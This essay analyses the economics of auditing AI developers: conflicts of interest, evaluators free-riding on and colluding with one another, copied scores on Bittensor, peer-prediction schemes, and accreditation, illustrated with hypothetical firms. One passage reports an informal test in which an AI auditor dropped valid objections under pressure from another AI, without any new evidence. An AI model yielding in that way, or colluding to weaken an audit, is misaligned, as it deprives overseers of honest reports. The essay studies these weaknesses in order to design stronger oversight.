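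Some evidence suggests that reputation and competition can make evaluators more accurate. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of ratings from 1997 to 2002 in which concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest. They also cite work on insurers, whose ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and on stock analysts, who benefited from competition. Analysts make short-term predictions, so their clients soon learn who was right, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But neither that premium nor the threat of losing certification stopped widespread false reporting.

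Reputation therefore seems to work best when mistakes come to light quickly and the people choosing the auditor care about accuracy, but it is a weak safeguard when the client chooses the auditor and mistakes come to light late.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The logic of the honesty condition applies to any auditor, but back-checks of AI audits will be less reliable than those in Gujarat, where two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney. Let d be the chance that a back-check exposes an auditor who shaded its findings, and e the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest one. Honest auditors now face some risk of a penalty too, so the condition without reputation becomes:

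R + q·(d − e)·F ≥ V

With V still 40, F still 200 and no reward, the regulator must check half of all audits if d is 0.5 and e is 0.1, compared with a fifth when checks are perfect. If d falls to 0.25, shading is profitable even if the regulator checks every audit. An auditor who shades then expects to lose 50 and an honest one 20, and the difference of 30 is less than the 40 gained by shading.

The size of d depends on what Alder did wrong. AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect, because a company can preserve the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. If Alder claims that the model complied with 1% of 1,000 requests, a back-checker can send the same requests again. A result of 10% would be strong evidence that Alder invented or misread its figures. But rerunning the tests would not show that Alder avoided split requests on purpose, and no measurement can settle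 whether "a minor limitation" was a fair description.

Clear standards would help with the wording. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit programmes they surveyed in other industries had specific rules for what the auditor must check, while the standards and scope of AI audits are often vague. A vague standard lowers d, because an auditor can defend almost any conclusion. It may also raise e, because a second auditor could honestly disagree with the first.

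The same auditors in Gujarat reported differently when their incentives changed, and this is the Gujarat result that carries over best to AI. The size of the improvement may not carry over. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could replace one another, a numerical limit for each pollutant and a legal right to inspect. AI has few evaluators, and an AI company usually decides what they may see. An evaluator that no longer needed Marlow's fee could still need its goodwill to get access, so V would fall by less than it did in Gujarat. A bonus for accuracy would also be harder to design, because rewarding agreement with a second auditor could encourage both to run the same obvious tests.

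The effect on pollution is even less certain to carry over. Plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and the worst polluters had the most to fear. A truthful report would change Marlow's behaviour only if customers or a regulator acted on it.

The S&P evidence suggests that payment by the auditee can bias even an established firm, though by a modest amount. The bias could be larger in AI audits, because borrowers publish accounts that outsiders can use to question a rating, whereas much of the evidence about an AI model stays inside the company. This difference also strengthens the argument that payment improves the flow of information. But according to Raji and colleagues, a company that controls publication can manipulate hired consultants' work even after they have the information. Their example is the conflicted reporting of an audit of HireVue, which sells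 AI tools for hiring.

Fitch's entry is a reason for caution about simply licensing more AI auditors, but Fitch was a third agency in a market with slow feedback. Feedback on AI varies in speed. Once Marlow releases its model, thousands of users may try split requests, and Alder's reputation could suffer within days. If the fault appears only in a model that Marlow uses internally, or contributes to a harm that no one can trace, Alder may never face consequences. Outsiders can also test a released model without Marlow's permission, much as agencies can rate corporate bonds without the issuer's. An unreleased model is closer to a structured security, because Marlow can keep a strict evaluator away from it.

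Replacing human auditors with AI systems would remove some of these motives, since a model has no career to protect, but the model might still give way to the company it is checking. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports an informal test with 150 borderline cases in which one AI system defended a decision and another audited it. The evidence always fell slightly short of what the rules required. When the defending system could not reply to the auditor's objections, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the defending system could reply, the auditor dropped its objection in 12% of cases without receiving any new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4%, and the remaining failures all involved whether a company had properly disclosed a model's weaknesses. A rule that only new evidence can reverse an objection might prevent these failures, but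 it would also stop an auditor from correcting an objection that was wrong from the start.

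## When do evaluators collude with each other, or leave the checking to others?

Three evaluators with no reason to please Marlow can still fail its customers. Testing is expensive, so each would rather rely on the others' work. They may also gain more by agreeing with each other than by reporting what they found, especially if their pay depends on agreement.

### The chance that nobody checks

Suppose testing Marlow's model for split requests costs an evaluator $10,000. If no one tests and someone discovers the fault after release, each evaluator that approved the model loses $50,000 in future business. One test would protect them all. An evaluator working alone would pay for it, but in a group each hopes another will. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies it to passers-by who could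 help an injured person.

Let c be the cost of the test, b the amount each evaluator gains if anyone tests, and n the number of evaluators. Suppose each skips the test with the same probability q. An evaluator that tests gets b − c for certain. One that skips gets b unless the other n − 1 all skip too, so it expects b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Evaluators will leave the choice to chance only if the two amounts are equal, which requires qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all n skip is then:

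P(nobody checks) = qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

| Evaluators | Chance that each one tests | Chance that nobody tests | Chance that nobody tests if each tester gets $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 6% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 8% |

A customer with ten evaluators gets about 1.6 tests on average, the same as a customer with two, but is four times as likely to get none.

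The calculation assumes that all evaluators have the same costs and benefits, that they decide at the same time without talking, and that one test always finds the fault. If they could talk, they might choose Alder to run the test. The chance that nobody tests would then fall to zero, but the customer would be paying several evaluators for one evaluator's work.

Experiments support only part of the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), people in larger groups are less likely to volunteer, but experiments have usually not found that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. The formula may therefore exaggerate the danger of adding evaluators. The paper also shows that the effect of group size can be in either direction when people choose how much effort to put in, rather than only whether to act.

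Paying each evaluator for its own test changes the result. The last column of the table shows what happens with a payment of $5,000, which halves the net cost of testing. With a payment above $10,000, testing is profitable whatever the others do, so everyone tests. The customer needs evidence of who did the work, such as the original test records, because otherwise Birch could claim the payment without testing.

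Free-riding can be harder to overcome if one volunteer is not enough. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) models groups that need at least k volunteers, who bear their costs even if too few others join. Suppose Marlow would dismiss a fault unless two evaluators reported it. If Alder expected no one else to test, it would waste $10,000 by testing alone. If nobody in the group is testing, this could keep anyone from starting.

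### Joint audits of company accounts

Some countries have required large companies to hire two audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's part and sign one report. Supporters argue that two firms will gather better evidence than one. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng et al., 2014) presents a model in which they may not, because each firm can save money by relying on the other.

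One model of joint audits starts from the assumption that a big audit firm can gather precise evidence more cheaply than a small one and loses more if the accounts turn out to be wrong. Under the model, two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm would, for a lower total fee. A big firm and a small firm together produce less precise evidence than the big firm alone. The fee result ignores the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could make a joint audit more expensive.

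In Denmark's joint audits, one firm sometimes left the work to the other. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, the French audit regulator H2A's summary of academic research, describes the Danish "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed a report on work that the other firm had done. A Danish guidance note of 1995 recommended that both firms take part in every stage but set no minimum share. Lunch auditing was apparently not widespread, but firms commonly divided the work unequally, and the term damaged the system's reputation.

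After a major financial scandal, the Danish Parliament voted in 2001 to make the second auditor optional. In 2005, 68% of listed companies used only one auditor, and by 2019 the share was 98%. The companies choosing whether to keep a second auditor were also the ones paying for it, so their choice doesn't prove that second auditors had been useless.

France has required two auditors for listed companies since 1966 and has kept the system by regulating how they share the work. Since 1993 they have had to come from different firms. A standard adopted in 2007 requires them to divide the work evenly and review each other's part. Each must also do enough to form an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The regulator checks for this in its inspections and believes the vast majority of joint audits are now balanced, though it is judging a system it supervises. Jemaa, Jeppesen and M'hirsi (2023), in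 *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*, report that big audit networks in France and Denmark tried to get around the joint audit rule in the 1980s.

Dividing the work evenly between two auditors may still not produce better audits. France requires large companies to have two auditors. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality in the context of the European blue chips* found that large French companies made about as many discretionary accounting adjustments, which can disguise poor results, as similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The French companies may have been more likely to beat an earnings target by a suspiciously small margin. The countries differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the second auditor.

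Evidence from Sweden is more favourable to joint audits. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* cites a 2012 study in which companies that chose to have two auditors had better credit ratings and a lower predicted risk of insolvency. But careful companies may be more likely to hire a second auditor, and Mazars (now Forvis Mazars) is an audit firm that benefits from demand for joint audits. Mazars also quotes a 2021 theoretical paper in which Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani, like Deng and colleagues, conclude that free-riding is most likely when the two auditors are dissimilar.

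This is awkward for AI auditing, where pairing an established evaluator with a new one would be a natural way to train more evaluators. A customer that wants such a pair could have both firms test separately for the most serious risks and divide only the remaining work.

### Copied scores on Bittensor

Evaluators who can see each other's results can free-ride by copying them. This became a problem on Bittensor, a computer network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for providing AI services. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), the network had 128 subnets in March 2026, each for a task such as generating images. In each subnet, "miners" do the task and "validators" score their work. Of the new currency that the subnet distributes, 41% goes to validators, 41% to miners, and the rest to the subnet's owner.

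*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) explains that validators earn more when they stake more currency and when their scores are close to the consensus. Suppose three validators with equal stakes test a miner and give it 60, 70 and 80 points. The consensus is the middle score, 70, so two of the three honest validators miss it. A fourth validator who copies the 70 without testing the miner matches the consensus.

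*The Weight Copying Problem*, in Bittensor's documentation, reports that many large copiers used this method and earned more per unit of stake than any honest validator. They also avoided the cost of testing. If enough validators did the same, a few honest ones would do all the real evaluation.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by the organisation that developed the network, proposed keeping the scores secret until everyone had submitted them. A validator combines its scores with a random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of the two. No one can work out the scores from the fingerprint, and the validator cannot find different scores that match it. After the deadline, the validator publishes the scores and the random number so that anyone can check them against the fingerprint. Without the random number, the same scores would always produce the same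 fingerprint, so a copier could recognise scores it had seen before. The network now encrypts the scores so that they are decrypted automatically after a set time.

*A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) uses a similar method for committees of computers that run AI models. Each fingerprint includes the computer's address, so another computer cannot copy the fingerprint and submit it as its own.

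Opentensor used past data from 30 subnets to simulate the effect of sealing. It gave each subnet an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's return below that of the median validator. The necessary delay ranged from 1.2 to 22.8 hours. In the other ten, no delay that Opentensor tried was enough.

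Copying remained worthwhile in all 30 subnets. A copier could instead lend its stake to an honest validator, who would keep 18% of the earnings. Lending would earn more only if copying earned less than 82% of the median return, which never happened. Longer delays also slow the recognition of good new miners, who may lose their places before the scores reflect their work. Opentensor later proposed an extra penalty for copiers in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024).

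Sealing works only if the right answer keeps changing. If the ranking of miners has barely changed since yesterday, a copier can submit yesterday's scores and still be close to the consensus. AI audits could have the same problem. If Marlow's new model has mostly the same faults as its last one, Birch could submit Alder's old findings in a sealed report and appear to have done careful work.

Evaluators can also seal work they did not do. Fuchsbauer, Garimidi and colleagues point out in *Non-Delegatable Commitments* (2025) that ordinary sealing methods let participants outsource a task and still claim credit for it. Alder and Birch could therefore buy the same findings from one contractor and seal them separately. They could also agree on their findings before the deadline.

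### Paying evaluators for agreement

Bittensor rewards validators for agreeing with each other because there is often no correct score to check theirs against. Economists have tried to design better schemes of this kind, called peer prediction, which pay evaluators based on how their reports relate to other evaluators' reports. Evaluators who examine the same thing carefully should agree more often than those who guess, so agreement can be a sign of effort.

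But they can also agree without effort. Suppose that Alder and Birch mark the same conversations with Marlow's model as harmful or harmless. Half are harmful, and each firm is right about 90% of them, with mistakes unrelated to the other's. They agree on 82% of conversations, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If each earns $1 whenever they agree, each makes an average of 82 cents per conversation by working honestly, minus the cost of reading it. If both mark everything harmless without reading, each earns $1 per conversation.

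That arrangement is stable. If Birch marks everything harmless and Alder reports honestly, their reports will match only half the time, so Alder would earn less for more work. The firms don't need an explicit agreement as long as each expects the other to mark everything harmless.

A later scheme by Shnayder and colleagues (2016) subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from how often each firm uses each verdict on other conversations. Two honest firms each mark half the conversations harmful, so they would agree half the time by chance and earn 82 − 50 = 32 cents. Two firms that mark everything harmless would always agree by chance, so they earn nothing. That arrangement is still stable, because Alder cannot earn anything while Birch marks everything harmless, but both firms would now prefer that both were honest.

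Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a weakness in this repair. Evaluators can usually see some feature of an item, such as an essay's length, without examining it properly. If half the conversations are long and length has nothing to do with harm, Alder and Birch could mark the long ones harmful and the short ones harmless. They would always agree while using each verdict half the time, so the scheme would pay them 50 cents for no work, compared with 32 cents for honest work.

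| What both firms do | Pay for agreement | Pay after subtracting chance agreement | Chance of matching a trusted checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | $0.82 | $0.32 | 82% |
| Mark everything harmless | $1.00 | $0 | 50% |
| Mark long conversations harmful | $1.00 | $0.50 | 50% |

Other schemes ask evaluators to predict their peers' reports as well as give their own verdicts. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on evaluators' reports, including these, can guarantee that honest reporting will earn them the most under two conditions. The evaluators can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to obtain, and the organiser does not know in advance how their honest findings would be distributed.

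They found that occasional checks by someone trustworthy work better. The last column of the table assumes a checker who is also right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the firms'. Suppose reading a conversation costs 10 cents, and Alder gets a $5 bonus each time it matches the checker. Reading raises the chance of a match by 32 percentage points, which is worth $1.60 on a checked conversation. Alder therefore has a reason to read everything if the checker reviews at least one conversation in 16. Its pay for unchecked conversations is fixed, so it gains nothing by coordinating with Birch.

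The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked on the same principle. An organiser could also combine trusted checks with peer prediction, but Gao and colleagues proved that, for a large set of peer-prediction schemes, this takes more trusted checks than relying on trusted checks alone. They had used trusted checks to grade students' reviews of each other's work in a large class over three years, and reported that the system worked well. Participants reported truthfully in some experiments on peer prediction, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

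Opentensor suggested a related method that needs no second reviewer, but left it for later work. The organiser secretly mixes in test cases with known answers and penalises evaluators who get them wrong. If one case in a hundred is a test, the penalty should be roughly a hundred times what an evaluator gains from one dishonest answer. For Marlow, a registrar could plant known faults in a test version of a model, but evaluators would have an incentive to look only for the types of fault that registrars usually plant.

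*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model as judge. Its theorems cover a model that deceives on its own, but not several models that collude. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) compared a related method with AI judges on outputs that someone had altered to mislead them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored above 0.70 at separating faithful outputs from problematic ones, while the judges scored between 0.54 and 0.67. This makes the method useful against manipulated text, but evaluators who coordinate their answers are a different threat.

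### Reviewers who trade favours

Academic reviewers have colluded even when no one paid them to agree. In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Michael Littman described a ring of colluding reviewers at an AI conference. A large AI conference might have 5,000 reviewers for 10,000 papers and accept 15% to 25% of the papers. Reviewers see the papers without the authors' names and say which ones they would like to review.

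Members of the ring told each other the titles of their papers, hid their connections and asked to review each other's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then wrote very positive reviews. Some lobbied the senior reviewers privately or sent threatening emails to honest reviewers. Some also changed their displayed names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

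Littman did not name the conference and relied on an unpublished investigation by its organisers. Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'plot promotions using conference collusion rings'* reports that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such behaviour. After the article appeared, other researchers told Littman they had seen it elsewhere in computer science.

A favourable review of a weak paper is hard to recognise as collusion because honest reviewers disagree so much. Littman cites a 2014 experiment in which two committees at a leading AI conference judged the same papers, and one rejected almost 60% of those the other accepted. AI auditors who agree to call a serious fault "a minor limitation" could likewise claim an honest difference of opinion.

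Conferences already hid authors' names, asked reviewers to declare conflicts and left the final assignment to the organisers. The ring got around all three defences. Littman wrote that organisers were considering dozens of further measures, each with possible drawbacks, and that it was not yet clear which to adopt. He thought better methods of assigning papers would close one loophole, but conferences also needed better tools for investigating suspected colluders.

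*Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) proposes assigning papers so that reviewers cannot easily return favours. If Ann reviews Ben's paper, Ben should not review Ann's, and the assignment should also avoid short review loops among three or more people. Such an assignment can be computationally hard to find, but the paper shows that one always exists in some realistic settings and gives a practical way to find good ones.

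This would be less effective for AI evaluators because there are few of them. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each review one of the others, and each receives one review, they must form a loop of three. A group of 20 could form a single loop of 20, so returning a favour would require everyone's cooperation. Even then, two firms could trade favours over several years or through payments that the organiser never sees. A reviewer from outside the group would break the loop.

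### Deposits lost for minority votes

Some designers try to prevent collusion by making auditors pay for wrong votes. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGIL, a system of this kind for checking "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that users add to AI agents. SIGIL does not audit AI companies, but a panel judging Marlow under the same rules would face similar incentives.

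At least five auditors pay a deposit, examine a skill separately and vote "safe", vote "unsafe" or abstain. Their votes count in proportion to their reputation, which starts at 100 and can reach 1,000. The system approves a skill if "safe" votes have at least 60% of the weight. An auditor with the highest reputation earns a standard reward for voting with the outcome, and a newcomer earns a tenth of that. Anyone who votes against the outcome loses twice the standard reward.

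Shen and colleagues simulated 600 rounds with 20 auditors, 5 of them malicious. Five auditors were drawn for each round. Each auditor started with 100 credits, gained 0.56 for a correct vote and lost 1.12 for an incorrect one.

| Type of auditor | Credits at the end | Reputation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 189 | 745 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 148 | 327 |
| Malicious, correct 30% of the time | 0 | 6 |
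| Malicious in half of its votes | 35 | 12 |

The result follows almost directly from the payments, because an auditor that loses twice as much for a wrong vote as it gains for a right one must be right two-thirds of the time to break even.

But the simulation rewards auditors for being correct, whereas SIGIL's actual rules reward them for agreeing with the outcome. These are the same only if the outcome is always right. With 5 malicious auditors among 20, a random panel of five has a 7% chance of containing at least three of them, or about 44 times in 600 rounds. The malicious auditors' low reputation would reduce their influence over time, but the simulation does not show what would happen to honest auditors they outvoted.

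Shen and colleagues also prove that honest voting is the only stable outcome of a single round, assuming the other 19 auditors vote truthfully and no bribe exceeds the penalty. Those assumptions fail if three of five equally reputable auditors agree to approve a dangerous skill. The three collect their rewards and any bribes, while the two honest auditors lose money.

Another of their simulations tested whether colluding auditors could get a malicious skill approved. With 40% of auditors malicious, they succeeded only 0.84% of the time, but the simulation's honest auditors never made mistakes, as real ones do. When Shen and colleagues combined the votes of six automated checking methods on real skills, the majority approved about 1.5% of the 779 malicious ones, or roughly 12, without any collusion. Under SIGIL's rules, an auditor who correctly objected to one of those skills would have lost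 part of its deposit.

Now suppose Alder finds the split requests and is certain that Marlow's model is unsafe. The standard reward is $1,000, and Alder thinks there is only a 20% chance that the majority has found the fault too. If it votes "unsafe", it expects to gain $200 and lose $1,600, a net loss of $1,400. If it votes "safe", it expects to gain $800 and lose $400, a net profit of $400. Whatever its evidence, Alder earns more by voting the way it expects the majority to vote. All five auditors could vote "safe" even if they had all found the fault, if each thought the others had missed it.

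SIGIL is designed to compensate dissenters who later prove right. If a new audit overturns an approval, those who voted "safe" each lose twice the standard reward, and the dissenters share 40% of that money. Suppose Alder was the only one of five to object. It lost $2,000 at first, then received $3,200 of the $8,000 that the other four lost when the approval was overturned. If it had voted "safe", it would have gained $1,000 and then lost $2,000. Objecting therefore pays better only if the chance of a reversal is at least 58%.

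The compensation is lower if Birch objects too. The three who approved lose $6,000, and Alder and Birch get $1,200 each, less than the $2,000 each originally lost. Each would need a 94% chance of reversal to prefer objecting to joining the majority. These figures leave out the reputation that dissenters gain after a reversal, which Shen and colleagues count as part of the compensation.

Newcomers have even more reason to avoid controversial cases. A newcomer gains $100 for agreeing with the outcome and loses $2,000 for disagreeing, so it must expect to agree 95% of the time to break even at first. Larger penalties would make this worse. When Shen and colleagues doubled the penalty to four times the standard reward, an auditor who was right 80% of the time lost 65 credits over 600 rounds. They chose the smaller penalty partly to keep honest auditors from avoiding difficult cases.

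A registrar could instead keep deposits only for misconduct it can prove, such as invented test records, and investigate minority findings without penalising them. Confirming a fault is much easier than finding one. If Alder supplies a conversation in which Marlow's model helped with a cyberattack, anyone with access to the same model can try the same prompts. If the model helps again, the fault is confirmed, no matter how many other auditors found nothing.

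## What does accreditation prove about an auditor?

Customers rarely have time to read Alder's test records or trace its owners, but they can ask whether it is accredited. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. It is good evidence that someone has examined a firm's staff, procedures and conflicts of interest, but weaker evidence that the firm did a particular job properly. For example, a German certifier with official authorisation visited a French factory eight times without discovering that it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

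### From company to accreditation body

Suppose Marlow wants to prove that it manages AI responsibly. It can use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the objectives, policies and processes that guide how an organisation develops or uses AI. Marlow hires a certifier to audit these processes and issue a certificate if they meet the standard.

The customer then needs a reason to trust the certifier. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, examines the certifier's staff and procedures and watches some of its audits. It assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

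Accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate each other and agree to recognise each other's decisions, so a customer in Japan does not have to investigate UKAS, the UK's accreditation body. These agreements cover only some standards. The agreement among members of the IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, covered seven of the 12 standards in ISO's annual survey, according to the IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021). No higher body accredits the accreditation bodies, so the system ultimately depends on their evaluations of each other.

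| Organisation | Who checks it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow | A certifier | Whether its AI processes meet ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certifier | An accreditation body | Whether its staff and procedures meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 |
| The accreditation body | Accreditation bodies in other countries | Whether they can accept its decisions as equal to their own |

Marlow's certificate would show the customer that the company has a process for finding and reducing risks, but not that the process found the split requests. Certifying the model itself would require a separate product standard. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't apply to Alder, Birch and Cedar, because they test models rather than certify management systems.

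Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a certifier can issue certificates without it. A customer can look for Marlow's certificate in IAF CertSearch, a global database of accredited certificates. ISO now uses the database for its annual survey, which counts only certifiers whose accreditation body belongs to the international association. This would exclude certifiers accredited by an invented body like Axact's.

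### Rules and uptake for AI certifiers

ISO's January 2025 final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from consulting for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if they call them inspections or assessments. Their staff may teach public courses with generic material and, during an audit, point out where a client could improve, but they may not recommend a specific solution.

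These rules would stop a certifier from designing Marlow's risk process and then certifying it, but the certifier would still have a motive to please Marlow, because Marlow chooses and pays the certifier.

The standard also includes rules for calculating how long an audit should take, based partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems. If accreditation bodies enforce these rules, certifiers will find it harder to compete by skipping work, as some auditors in Gujarat probably did.

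The draft requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover is for failures in certifying the management system, and the draft states that it is not product liability cover. If someone used Marlow's model to attack a hospital, the hospital probably could not claim on it.

Certifiers have been quick to seek accreditation. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven were close to receiving it for ISO/IEC 42001 and that 12 more were applying. BSI, the British standards body, had been accredited by British, Dutch and American bodies by March 2026 (BSI, 2026). Lagonsin (2026) reports in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the joint Australian and New Zealand body had accredited four certifiers by September.

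No one seems to have published a worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, though GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists about 1.5 million certificates for quality management and 97,000 for information security.

### The breast implants that passed

Medical device certification has a longer record. In the EU, riskier devices need approval from a notified body, a certifier that a national government has designated. The directive that formerly governed these devices required notified bodies to be independent, employ enough scientific staff and have liability insurance, much as accreditation does.

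The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess the quality system behind its breast implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the facts, as a German court described them, in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

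Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the certifier could have discovered the fraud from delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the appeal court said announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. The Court of Justice then ruled that the directive allowed notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices and demand records, but did not generally require them to do so. They did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Patients' right to compensation from a notified body that failed to act on such evidence depended on national law.

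French judges concluded that the certifier TÜV Rheinland had evidence of a problem at PIP, a breast implant maker. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), an appeal court found an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. The court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages to more than 13,000 women. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, noted in *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023) that PIP's accounts showed too little approved gel for its production, and none in 2004. It held that this shortfall justified a surprise visit.

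The French and German courts give different accounts of what the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, saw. In a related ruling, the Cour de cassation wrote that the auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing accounts, but the German court found that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected business records. The auditors either did not look at the figures or looked and failed to compare them with the number of implants.

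TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that French appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021. But Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that the 2023 rulings definitively confirmed the certifier's liability. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe similar French rulings from 2024.

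TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with unapproved silicone. TÜV Rheinland was a real organisation with official authorisation, so checking its credentials would not have protected any patient. Comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it made might have. An AI auditor could make a similar comparison. If an AI developer claims to have run a million test conversations before release, its computing records should show them.

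### Certifiers willing to help

In 2012 reporters from The Telegraph and the *British Medical Journal* tested how strict medical device certifiers were. Experts wrote a file for a fictitious hip replacement modelled on a banned product that had reportedly harmed thousands of patients. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, the hip received provisional approval in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. A representative of one certifier told the reporters that it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and its fee depended on whether the product passed.

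Certifiers and governments disputed parts of the story. An SGS spokesman said the company would have found the hip's problems in its technical review and denied approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reports that Hungarian certifiers had not issued a certificate, signed a contract or made an offer, because they had too little data about the device.

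Provisional approvals and sales talks do not show how many certifiers would have approved the hip after a full review. But a manufacturer could apply to any notified body with the right authorisation, so it needed only one lenient certifier to get the product onto the EU market, even if stricter ones refused it.

The European Commission first responded to these weaknesses with a recommendation on how notified bodies should carry out unannounced audits, but the recommendation created no new obligations. The 2017 medical device regulation, which replaced the directive, made these audits compulsory.

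### Evidence that inspecting auditors works

The United States has a stronger form of oversight for the auditors of public companies. These firms once relied on peer review, in which accountants assessed each other's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a separate inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which began inspections in 2003. Its inspectors review audits that a firm has completed, whereas accreditation mainly tests whether a firm can do good work.

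More than 600 small auditors, each with fewer than 100 clients registered with the US securities regulator, left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that the auditors that left were worse than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and those that were reviewed or inspected received more severe reports. Their former clients were also more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that they might go out of business. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved audit quality by giving poor auditors a reason to leave.

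Some of these measures are biased towards that conclusion. An auditor that disliked outside checks would have scored badly and would probably have left when the checks became compulsory, even if its audits were sound. Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, measured how much clients relied on discretionary adjustments in their accounts and how often they later had to correct those accounts. On these measures, the auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them. The additional warnings are still some evidence of improvement, though they could also mean that new auditors were more cautious with unfamiliar clients.

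Inspection may also improve the firms that stay. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) links more frequent inspection to more rigorous and better-informed decisions by auditors. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share* concludes that, overall, research suggests inspections have raised audit quality.

But customers may not be able to use the results. Lennox and Pittman found that audit clients did not see PCAOB inspection reports as a valuable signal of quality. Peer review reports also became less informative after PCAOB inspections began, because peer reviewers covered less. Inspection can make auditors more careful even if nobody reads the reports, but it does little to help a customer choose between Alder and Birch.

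Nor did inspection prevent the BF Borgers case, which arose almost two decades after inspections began.

### Where accreditation is weak

Accreditation bodies usually depend on fees from the certifiers they accredit, which gives them a motive like Alder's. They lose a client if they withdraw recognition from a large certifier. This pressure is weaker for a body such as UKAS, which has no domestic rival. But certifiers can seek accreditation abroad, as the Frankfurt firm DQS (2026) did when it obtained recognition for ISO/IEC 42001 from an American body. BSI has three accreditations, so it would still be accredited if it lost one.

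The threat of losing accreditation can be powerful because the loss would affect all of a certifier's clients. Suppose a certifier has 500 clients and the accreditation body reads 10 of their files each year, which gives it a 2% chance of reading Marlow's. If losing accreditation would cost the certifier $5 million, the expected penalty for softening the findings of Marlow's audit is $100,000, more than the $40,000 Marlow is worth as a client.

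This assumes that the accreditation body recognises every bad audit and withdraws accreditation each time. If it recognises half of them and withdraws accreditation in a tenth of those cases, the expected penalty falls to $5,000 and shading the audit becomes profitable.

A bad audit is hard to recognise from the file alone, because an auditor can write a complete file about work it did not do. UKAS also sends assessors to watch certifiers at work, but a certifier that knows it is being watched will probably do its best work. Unannounced back-checks like those in Gujarat avoid both problems.

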